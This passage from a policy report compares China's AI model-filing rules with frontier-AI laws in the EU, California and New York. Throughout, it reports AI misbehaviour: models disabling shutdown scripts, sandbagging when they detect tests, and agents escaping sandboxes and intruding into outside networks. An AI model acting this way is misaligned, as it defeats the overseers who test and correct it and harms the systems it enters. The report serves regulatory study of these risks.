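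Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of capability test that frontier developers already use. The first consists of questions about dangerous knowledge, and the second gives the model a task with many steps. The third, an "uplift" study, measures how much more people can do with the model than with the tools they already have. The table compares what the two approaches could find.

| Risk | What a content test could catch | What a capability test would measure |
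|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | An answer with forbidden instructions | How much further a novice gets with the model than with a search engine |
| Cyberattack | Malware written on request | Whether the model can break into a realistic network without help |
| Loss of human control | Very little, because the danger lies in actions | Whether the model copies itself, evades a shutdown or hides its abilities from testers |

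The pass marks don't suit these risks either. A regulator can tolerate one bad answer in ten if the bad answers are merely offensive, but a single working recipe for a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster.

TC260, the standards committee behind the filing tests, told companies in a February 2024 text to pay attention to long-term risks, specifically models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, according to Zhang and colleagues. They call the text a draft, but the translation they cite appears to be of the final document that TC260 released that month. Neither that document nor the 2025 standard includes a test for these risks.

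### Models that never reach the review

The public-opinion trigger works for controlling speech because a model with no public users can hardly sway the public. But it does not cover models that a developer uses internally, shares with a research partner or offers only abroad, however dangerous they are.

Some of the harm that worries frontier regulators can happen before a model's public launch. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document, describes models that broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that had escaped in this way carried out an intrusion in July 2026, which the model repository Hugging Face later analysed. A Chinese company could run a similar test without filing anything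 first. Cybersecurity and criminal law might apply, but only after the agents had done the damage.

### Can a developer publish a model's weights without approval?

A developer can probably release a model's weights without filing under the Interim Measures. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and change it. The Interim Measures cover generative services offered to the public in China and don't mention weights. A developer who only uploads weights isn't generating text or images for anyone, but whoever builds a public chatbot from them is offering a service and would normally have to file.

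Early practice fits this reading. Zhipu AI released the weights of ChatGLM-6B months before the authorities cleared its chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists "open-source exemptions" as a pillar of Chinese AI regulation. Both companies benefit from such an exemption, but the Interim Measures contain none by that name. The article may mean the general exemption for work that isn't offered to the public.

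Some doubt remains because a developer who releases weights might count as a "technical supporter" under the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Leading developers usually also run a chatbot, so officials may see some version of the model. But the developer has to file because of the chatbot, and it may already have released the weights of a newer version.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why the timing of tests matters. Moonshot released the open-weight model in July 2026, and it came near the top on coding and agentic tasks, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. In August the model bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials may have run a comparable test before the release, but they have not published any such result. Moonshot could correct the copy on its own servers but not the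 copies other people had downloaded.

TC260 acknowledges this problem in its framework, noting that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that no developer can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can't easily audit them. Open weights have defensive uses too. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the July intrusion after more restricted American models proved less useful.

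The government may limit some releases for other reasons. Hogue-Spears reports that in July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such a limit could keep dangerous weights off the internet, but it would protect the models as strategic assets without requiring anyone to test them. Some developers may also be releasing models more gradually. Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*, noted a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that September.

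### What the official guidance covers

TC260 has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. The first came out on 9 September 2024 (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024) and the second on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It wrote that version under the CAC's guidance and with one of the agency's technical centres, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

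| Version | How it treats the most serious risks |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Does not rule out that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0 (2025) | Adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence, a principle of preventing loss of control, and grades of risk |
| 3.0 (2026) | Adds self-improving AI and autonomous cyberattacks, and calls for shared norms on catastrophic risks |

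In the second version, TC260 also warned of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" (quoted by Zhang and colleagues). That version grades a system by where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Intelligence is the factor closest to a capability threshold, and the filing rules have no equivalent.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Version 2.0 is useful evidence of their thinking, but inspectors cannot use it as grounds to punish a company.

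Version 3.0 draws more on behaviour that researchers and companies have already reported. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, which matters a great deal to any regulator who plans to rely on tests. On catastrophic risks, TC260 calls for research into norms that everyone could accept, which suggests it doesn't think such norms exist yet.

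TC260's emergency response guidelines, published as a draft in December 2024 and in final form in September 2025, explain what a company should do when something goes wrong. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency management: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues note that the guidelines recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of what users enter and what models produce. A company that followed this advice might notice a customer using its model to attack a network, but it wouldn't necessarily learn before launch that the model was capable of the attack.

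Chinese authorities can act quickly without a testing regime. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use in state firms and agencies. The national computer emergency response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for all agents, in which they called on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, final decisions rest with the user.

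More detailed standards may follow. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which a major standards body identified 11 threats from AI agents and proposed eight new standards.

### What companies promised and what they published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the weaknesses they found. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues read the phrase as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but it is vague enough that a company could keep the promise in many ways without assessing catastrophic misuse.

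The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a much more specific framework that month. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and uses two kinds of threshold. If a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add safeguards and oversight before going further. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework recommends using published tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills to judge how close a model is to the lines. The two organizations meant it as an example for other developers, who have no obligation to adopt it.

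Chinese companies have published little about testing for catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not released the findings. In 2025 Alibaba described its work on alignment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content screening, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. That account was general and didn't include results outsiders could check.

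Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, had gone further at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not deploy a model. As of December 2025, none of the three had published a framework. Eight of the 20 signatories worldwide had not published one, so the problem isn't unique to China.

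China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which opened in February 2025 and links universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represented China abroad and didn't test frontier models itself. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expects a new world AI organisation to take over even that role.

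Some of the association's members do run tests, however. Singer and colleagues name the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Their tests cover everything from answers that damage China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. In November 2025 CAICT published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two high risk. It looked in part at how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. This evaluation is much closer to a dangerous-capability test than anything in the filing standard.

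### Could the filing system require safety policies?

Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators accept a model for filing only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to specific tests, thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, and precautions at each threshold. For example, a model might cross a biology threshold if it helps novices complete twice as many steps of a mock laboratory procedure as a search engine does. The developer could promise to keep that model's weights private and offer the model only to approved laboratories.

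The proposal would fit into the existing review. Companies already submit documents on training data and monitoring, so they could also submit a safety policy that sets several thresholds above the model's current level. They already run content tests, and the authorities could add the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations to these. Developers might choose their own thresholds, or regulators might prescribe the precautions.

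The argument assumes that China's leaders want to prevent AI catastrophes, that safety policies would help and that the filing system could enforce them.

There is good evidence that Chinese officials are concerned about AI risks. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, a national emergency plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, which is reasonable, although the list doesn't specify what kind of AI incident officials expect. Singer and colleagues judged that the leaders' immediate priority was innovation and economic growth. A test that held back China's best model would show whether safety or growth mattered more to them.

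Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies help only if the thresholds are sensible and companies keep their promises. They point out that Anthropic, which published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They conclude that governments should make safety policies compulsory. That would stop a company from abandoning its policy altogether, but a company that set its own thresholds could still set them too high to matter.

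Like Zhang and colleagues, Hogue-Spears is optimistic about enforcement, and argues that extending the review to capabilities would need "no new legal theory, only new standards". The authorities can keep a chatbot offline until its developer has changed it. But a condition attached to filing would not cover internal models, research systems and probably published weights. It would also apply only once the model was finished, whereas Zhang and colleagues want precautions throughout development. Their alternative, a duty written into a future national law, could avoid both problems.

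### Who could judge the results?

A regulator with the authority to demand a test may lack the skill to judge it, and a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Content examiners have to recognise forbidden answers, but people judging a capability test have to know whether the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough attempts, and whether its safety training or deliberate underperformance hid what it could do. For biology, they also need to know whether a plausible procedure would work in a laboratory.

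The numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard apply to counts of bad answers, refusals and faulty training data. Zhang and colleagues see them as a sign that regulators are willing to set "capability-based" requirements. The thresholds are useful evidence that regulators will set a number and expect companies to meet it, but they require little of the expertise a capability test needs.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert in the same report described a plan to combine companies' self-assessments with outside verification and official spot checks. The authorities are also building a safety benchmark, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists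 its concerns as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

The CAC could get help with testing from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some lawyers believe it already outsources part of its content testing. But the laboratory also develops models, and its chatbot was among the first the authorities approved, so it would be testing its competitors' models and perhaps its own. The CAC could check its testers by giving them several models whose abilities it already knew, including one trained to hide a dangerous skill. A team that missed the hidden skill wouldn't be ready to approve a frontier model.

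### Which documents bind?

The table separates legal duties from guidance and promises.

| Document | Legal force | Duty to test for catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | None |
| Filing standard, GB/T 45654-2025 | Formally voluntary, but a benchmark for filing | None |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (in force 2026) | Binding | None for developers; its AI article sets tasks for the state |
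| Measures on human-like AI interaction (2026) | Binding | None; they address emotional harm and dependence |
| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines of uncertain force | No specific test known |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024–2026) | Not binding | None, though it describes the risks |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Not binding | None |
| Industry commitments (2024 and 2025) | Voluntary | A general promise to assess risks |
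| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework (2025) | Voluntary | Recommended tests and thresholds |

The newest binding rules still concentrate on services and their users. According to a University of Cologne commentary, the rules for AI companions require a security assessment when a service launches, makes a major technical change, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The review after a major technical change is a useful precedent, because such a change can give a model new abilities. But a small team with a very dangerous model and no public users would fall outside these rules. Enforcement has had a similar focus. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to labelling and new rules for particular sectors.

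A national AI law could go further, but China has been preparing one for years. The State Council's legislative plans mentioned it in 2023 and 2024, and a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. In early November, officials announced plans for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, along with safety standards covering development through deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports. By early December, China had apparently adopted no binding rule aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models.

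Scholars have written several drafts of their own, none of which has official force. A model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to maintain a system for managing them. A group based at Nanjing University has since produced another model law.

The November plan could matter more than another edition of the framework because it covers development. If the eventual law required developers to test models before using them internally or publishing their weights, it would close the largest gap in the current rules. But if it kept the public-opinion trigger, a new list of dangerous capabilities would still apply only to models about to be offered to the public.

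## Which lessons carry over to frontier-model laws elsewhere?

Much of China's experience applies to frontier-model laws in the European Union and the United States, but mainly as guidance on drafting. It shows what goes wrong when a law registers families of models, covers only public services or leaves a duty vague. It is less useful for judging dangerous capabilities, because China's filing rules have never required officials to do that.

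### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of all general-purpose AI models and adds more for models that pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers must also give information to companies that build on their models.

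Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on labelling, which they can use to show that they comply. Zhang and colleagues explain that signatories commit to having a safety framework before putting a model on the market. The framework sets risk tiers by capability, with at least one tier above anything current models can do. It should also define "trigger points" for further evaluations, based, for example, on the amount of training or who can use the model.

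Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's main powers as demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering developers to reduce risks, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company just for refusing an information request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says evaluators can access source code.

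The first test came quickly, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

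California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety policy called a "frontier AI framework". The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

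New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act copies California's thresholds and most of its duties, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to administer the law (New York State Assembly, 2026). The office was still hiring its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

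| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| At release | Risk assessment and safety framework | Published report with a summary of risk assessments | Same as California |
| After an update | Further evaluation at trigger points, under the code | New report if the developer has "substantially modified" the model | Same as California |
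| Internal use | Disputed | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same, but the office must agree to any other schedule |
| Incident reports | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
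| Power to block a model | Yes, by restricting market access | None | None on safety grounds, but a developer must file a disclosure statement to operate |

A federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Zhang and colleagues note that such an order generally can't override state laws without an act of Congress. As of 4 November 2026, Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. SB 53 includes a clause that yields to any conflicting federal law, as the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) shows. Meanwhile, more states are legislating. Illinois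 also has a law, which starts in 2027, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### File versions, not families

Chinese filings cover families of models, so DeepSeek could release one version after another under the same public entry. This does limited harm under a content rule, because a new version can keep the same filters and anyone can see what it writes. It matters more under a law on capabilities, because an update can give a model abilities that nobody has tested, and adding abilities is often the purpose of further training.

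Both American laws rightly tie reporting to model releases. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. But the developer decides what counts as substantial, and the laws only require its framework to describe how it decides. One developer might report every update that improves its model's hacking skills, while another reports only models with a new name.

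Britain's register of government algorithms has the same weakness. Pi and colleagues found that each public body decides which changes are important enough to report, with no deadline and no penalty for failing to report them. The police forces that left their entry on a domestic abuse tool out of date had little reason to correct it. The British register has nothing to do with the Party or content control, so finding the same weakness there makes this lesson more likely to hold elsewhere.

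The lesson carries over, and the fix is easy. A law could require a dated list of every released version and the tests the developer ran on each. New York's office could probably require this under its power to add reporting rules. California would probably need to amend its act, because the annual review of its definitions doesn't include "substantially modified". The European code's trigger points come closest to a solution, provided developers don't set them so far apart that important updates fall between them.

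### Every trigger has a blind spot

China's public-opinion trigger does not cover dangerous models that have no public users. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, so rules triggered by a public launch would have applied too late.

The American laws cover some internal use. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. New York also requires it to have a current disclosure statement before it develops a frontier model, even one it never releases. Officials still depend on the developer's own account. A developer that does few assessments may not have much to summarise, although its framework must explain how it handles these risks.

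A trigger based on computing power can also miss efficient models. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure that Prabhakar and colleagues cite, to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The chips could perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives an upper limit:

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a fifth of the American threshold, and the real figure was lower because chips don't run at full speed for weeks. R1 would have met the threshold only if its additional training had used at least four times that much computing. Yet R1 performed about as well as the best American models of its day. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. State officials must recommend updates to the thresholds every year from 2027.

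Europe has a lower threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it, but the EU's AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the act reaches that far, a dispute Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open. If the act does not reach that far, a developer could run its riskiest experiments outside it, much as a Chinese developer can.

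This lesson applies more strongly abroad than in China. A frontier law needs at least two triggers, one for training or using a powerful model and another for releasing it. It also needs a way to add models that turn out to be more capable than their computing power suggests.

### Vague duties need standards

Less than three months after detailed rules replaced China's vague labelling duty, the CAC summoned app operators over specific faults. This worked because a label is easy to measure. The same approach would be harder to apply to a frontier model's biological weapons capability, which has no equally simple measure.

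New York faced this problem while drafting its law. Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by bringing the text closer to California's, so officials can now check whether a developer has published its framework, followed it and reported incidents on time. But the developer still chooses the capability thresholds and the precautions.

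AEI argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. China's experience only partly counters this argument. TC260 published its requirements for generative AI in February 2024, and a revised national standard was in force 21 months later, so a standard can be updated in under two years. But the revision kept the same 31 risks, and updating a standard to keep up with new capabilities would be much harder.

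Hogue-Spears expects European technical standards to turn the AI Act into instructions for engineers, as China's templates did for its rules. The committee writing the standards is working on ten areas, and its first candidate standard went out for public comment in October 2025. The standards mainly support the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 and August 2028. For frontier models, the nearest substitute is the code of practice.

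The lesson therefore carries over only in part. Regulators could begin by standardising how developers run and report tests, without setting a pass mark. A developer would have to disclose how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether the testers tried a version without safety training. Officials could then compare models properly, even if they couldn't yet agree on how much capability is too much.

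### A notification can become a licence

China's written rules let companies file after launch, but in practice officials test chatbots first and keep them offline until satisfied. This was possible because officials had wide discretion over what to ask for, and companies couldn't operate public chatbots without official acceptance.

European regulators can also block a model, but they have less discretion than China's. A developer doesn't need approval to launch, and an implementing regulation from the European Commission sets out procedures for evaluations, outside experts and fines. Officials could still apply some informal pressure. The AI Office spent a year holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before it could fine anyone. A developer that fears an investigation might delay a launch until officials seem content, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

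Hogue-Spears goes further, arguing that Europe already has a version of China's launch gate. The main evidence is Article 83, under which national authorities can eventually withdraw an AI system if its provider doesn't supply missing documents. But the rules requiring those documents apply to high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. European authorities also act after finding a fault, whereas Chinese officials test every large model before launch.

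New York has more of the discretion. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the office's power to make rules as broad. Spangler reports that Hochul has also suggested the state could require an AI "kill switch". Currently, the act lists only details such as ownership and contacts, and it doesn't allow the office to reject a statement because a model seems dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek larger penalties for other violations.

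This lesson carries over as a warning of what could happen under other laws, not as a prediction. A legislature that wants models reviewed before launch should say so in the law, set a deadline for the review, require written reasons for any refusal and give developers a right of appeal. If it wants only notification, it should state in the law that developers may launch as soon as they have filed.

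### Give resellers duties they can carry out

The CAC's case against a Jiangsu reseller shows that a company can offer powerful models to the public without having built any of them. Chinese law gives most duties to whoever runs the public service. That makes sense for content, because the operator can see the questions and answers, but less sense for capabilities, because a small reseller can hardly test whether a model could help design a pathogen.

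But the reseller may know things the developer doesn't. If it sends all its customers' requests through one account, the developer sees a single busy customer, and only the reseller can tell that one person sent thousands of questions about hospital networks.

The AI Act requires developers to inform companies that build on their models, while the American laws put duties only on frontier developers. Someone who downloads a frontier model and trains it to stop refusing seems to fall outside both American laws, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's act also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. That is fair, but it leaves a gap if that other party had no duty to prevent the harm.

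Frontier-model laws elsewhere should also assign duties, but divide them differently than China does. Developers should test the models, and resellers should keep logs and report signs of serious misuse. Checking every user's identity, as China does, would end anonymous use. A law could instead limit identity checks to customers who buy very large volumes or use the most capable models.

### Measure results, not activity

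The CAC can report how many posts it removed and how many services filed, but not what share of AI content carries a label. American officials may soon produce similar figures, since California must publish an annual summary of reported safety incidents from 2027 and New York from 2028. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers were reporting more honestly.

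Prabhakar and colleagues score the written AI policies of eight jurisdictions. They say they don't estimate whether enforcement works, so a country could get a high score for a law that nobody follows.

Counting catastrophes wouldn't help much, because they are rare. If the chance of a catastrophe were 45 percent every year, a country would still have about a 5 percent chance of going five years without one (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out little more than extremely high risks.

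Regulators need measures that can reveal a problem earlier. They could have outside testers repeat a sample of developers' evaluations and publish how often the results agree. They could also plant a dangerous skill in a test model and record how many teams find it. New York may have the staff for this. It is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help the new office review safety frameworks. 張 reports that the state plans to bring in more than 80 researchers. The lesson carries over fully, but the remedy is harder to apply than it is for labels, where an auditor can upload known files and count how many get labelled.

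### One model, three updates and a secret successor

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue offers a chatbot in China, Europe, California and New York in 2027. It trained the chatbot's model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so all the laws apply. The first update makes the chatbot friendlier. The second adds training that makes it much better at finding weaknesses in software, and the third lets the same model browse the web and run programs. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers use a stronger, unreleased model.

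| Step | China | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Algorithm filing, large-model filing with official tests, and labels | Notification, risk assessment and safety framework; no approval needed | Published report with risk summaries; in New York, also a disclosure statement |
| Friendlier tone | Probably nothing new | Probably nothing new | Probably nothing new |
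| Better at hacking | New in-house safety assessment if the update is important; report any change to the filed information | Further evaluation if the update reaches a trigger point | New report if the developer considers the model substantially modified |
| Web and program access | Same, and perhaps a security assessment of the new function | Same, because new access may be a trigger point | Unclear, because the model itself hasn't changed |
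| Stronger internal model | Nothing under the Interim Measures | Notification may apply; other duties disputed | Regular summaries of any risk assessment |

China is strictest with the original chatbot and loosest with the hacking update. Its officials test the chatbot before anyone can use it, but the assessment after the update covers only the 31 content risks. The developer could therefore complete every Chinese procedure without measuring the new hacking skill, which is the most important change.

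If the internal model escapes during a test and breaks into another company's network, as happened in 2026, but nobody gets hurt, the American laws might not require an incident report. Their definitions mostly require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not come from an evaluation designed to provoke it. A model that simply found an open route to the internet might not qualify.

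The European code calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but the AI Act may not cover the test. China's Interim Measures don't cover the internal model. The near miss most useful to regulators could therefore go unreported in all three places. A short amendment could require developers to report any escape into an outside system, even if it causes no injury.

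### Would these lessons survive outside China?

Chinese companies have unusually strong reasons to cooperate with the CAC, which is part of the Party and can suspend their services. American developers can refuse more easily. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would not promise to hold back models that hadn't passed independent safety tests, according to 張. We therefore can't predict American compliance from Chinese compliance. But the lessons on versions, triggers and resellers still carry over, because they come from gaps in the rules that remain even when companies are willing to obey.

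Chinese app stores have to check filings, so a company without a filing number can lose its customers. In Europe and the United States, many businesses reach frontier models directly through an API, and anyone can download open weights from a website. App stores would therefore be a poor place to check these models, though stores in China are no better at stopping people from downloading weights. Regulators elsewhere could not enforce a filing duty for public apps as easily as the CAC does.

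A more serious objection is that labeling rules deal with content, while frontier-model laws aim to prevent catastrophes. Inspectors can find a missing label in minutes, and they get thousands of chances to learn from mistakes. They may get no second chance with a model that helps someone start an epidemic. This especially weakens the lesson on standards, since success with labels is little evidence of whether a test for a model's ability to help build weapons would work. The lesson about versions is less affected, because a regulator needs to know which model it is dealing with whatever the risk.

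Finally, China is a single case, which can show that a problem is possible but not how often it occurs. Other regulators' experience can help, as Britain's does for the lesson about versions, but this report has no such support for the lesson about notification turning into licensing. That lesson is the most tentative because it depends most on Chinese institutions.

### Does review before launch invite political control?

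A government with the power to keep dangerous models offline can also use it to block models for what they say. China does both through the same review. Officials use secret questions and issue no formal refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether they delayed a chatbot over faulty medical advice or an answer about Tiananmen.

China's review was political from the start, so it isn't evidence that a safety review becomes political over time. The Interim Measures required "socialist core values", and Chinese internet companies had censorship duties long before that. The more worrying evidence is that the review became much stricter without any change in the published rules. An elected government with similar discretion could add political demands in the same way.

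A law can reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for refusal to specific capabilities and letting developers challenge a decision in court. Independent laboratories could run the tests, so that officials don't choose the questions alone. These safeguards wouldn't stop a government that controlled the courts and the laboratories, but they would make interference easier to see.

California and New York avoid the problem by letting developers decide whether to launch a model. As a result, a developer may release a model even if its own tests reveal a serious danger, as long as it follows its framework and reports the results truthfully. Europe's power to restrict a model could prevent that, but "harmful manipulation," one of the code's four risk categories, needs particular care. Whether a model helps with nerve gas is a factual question, but applying the manipulation category could require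 officials to decide which kinds of political persuasion are acceptable.
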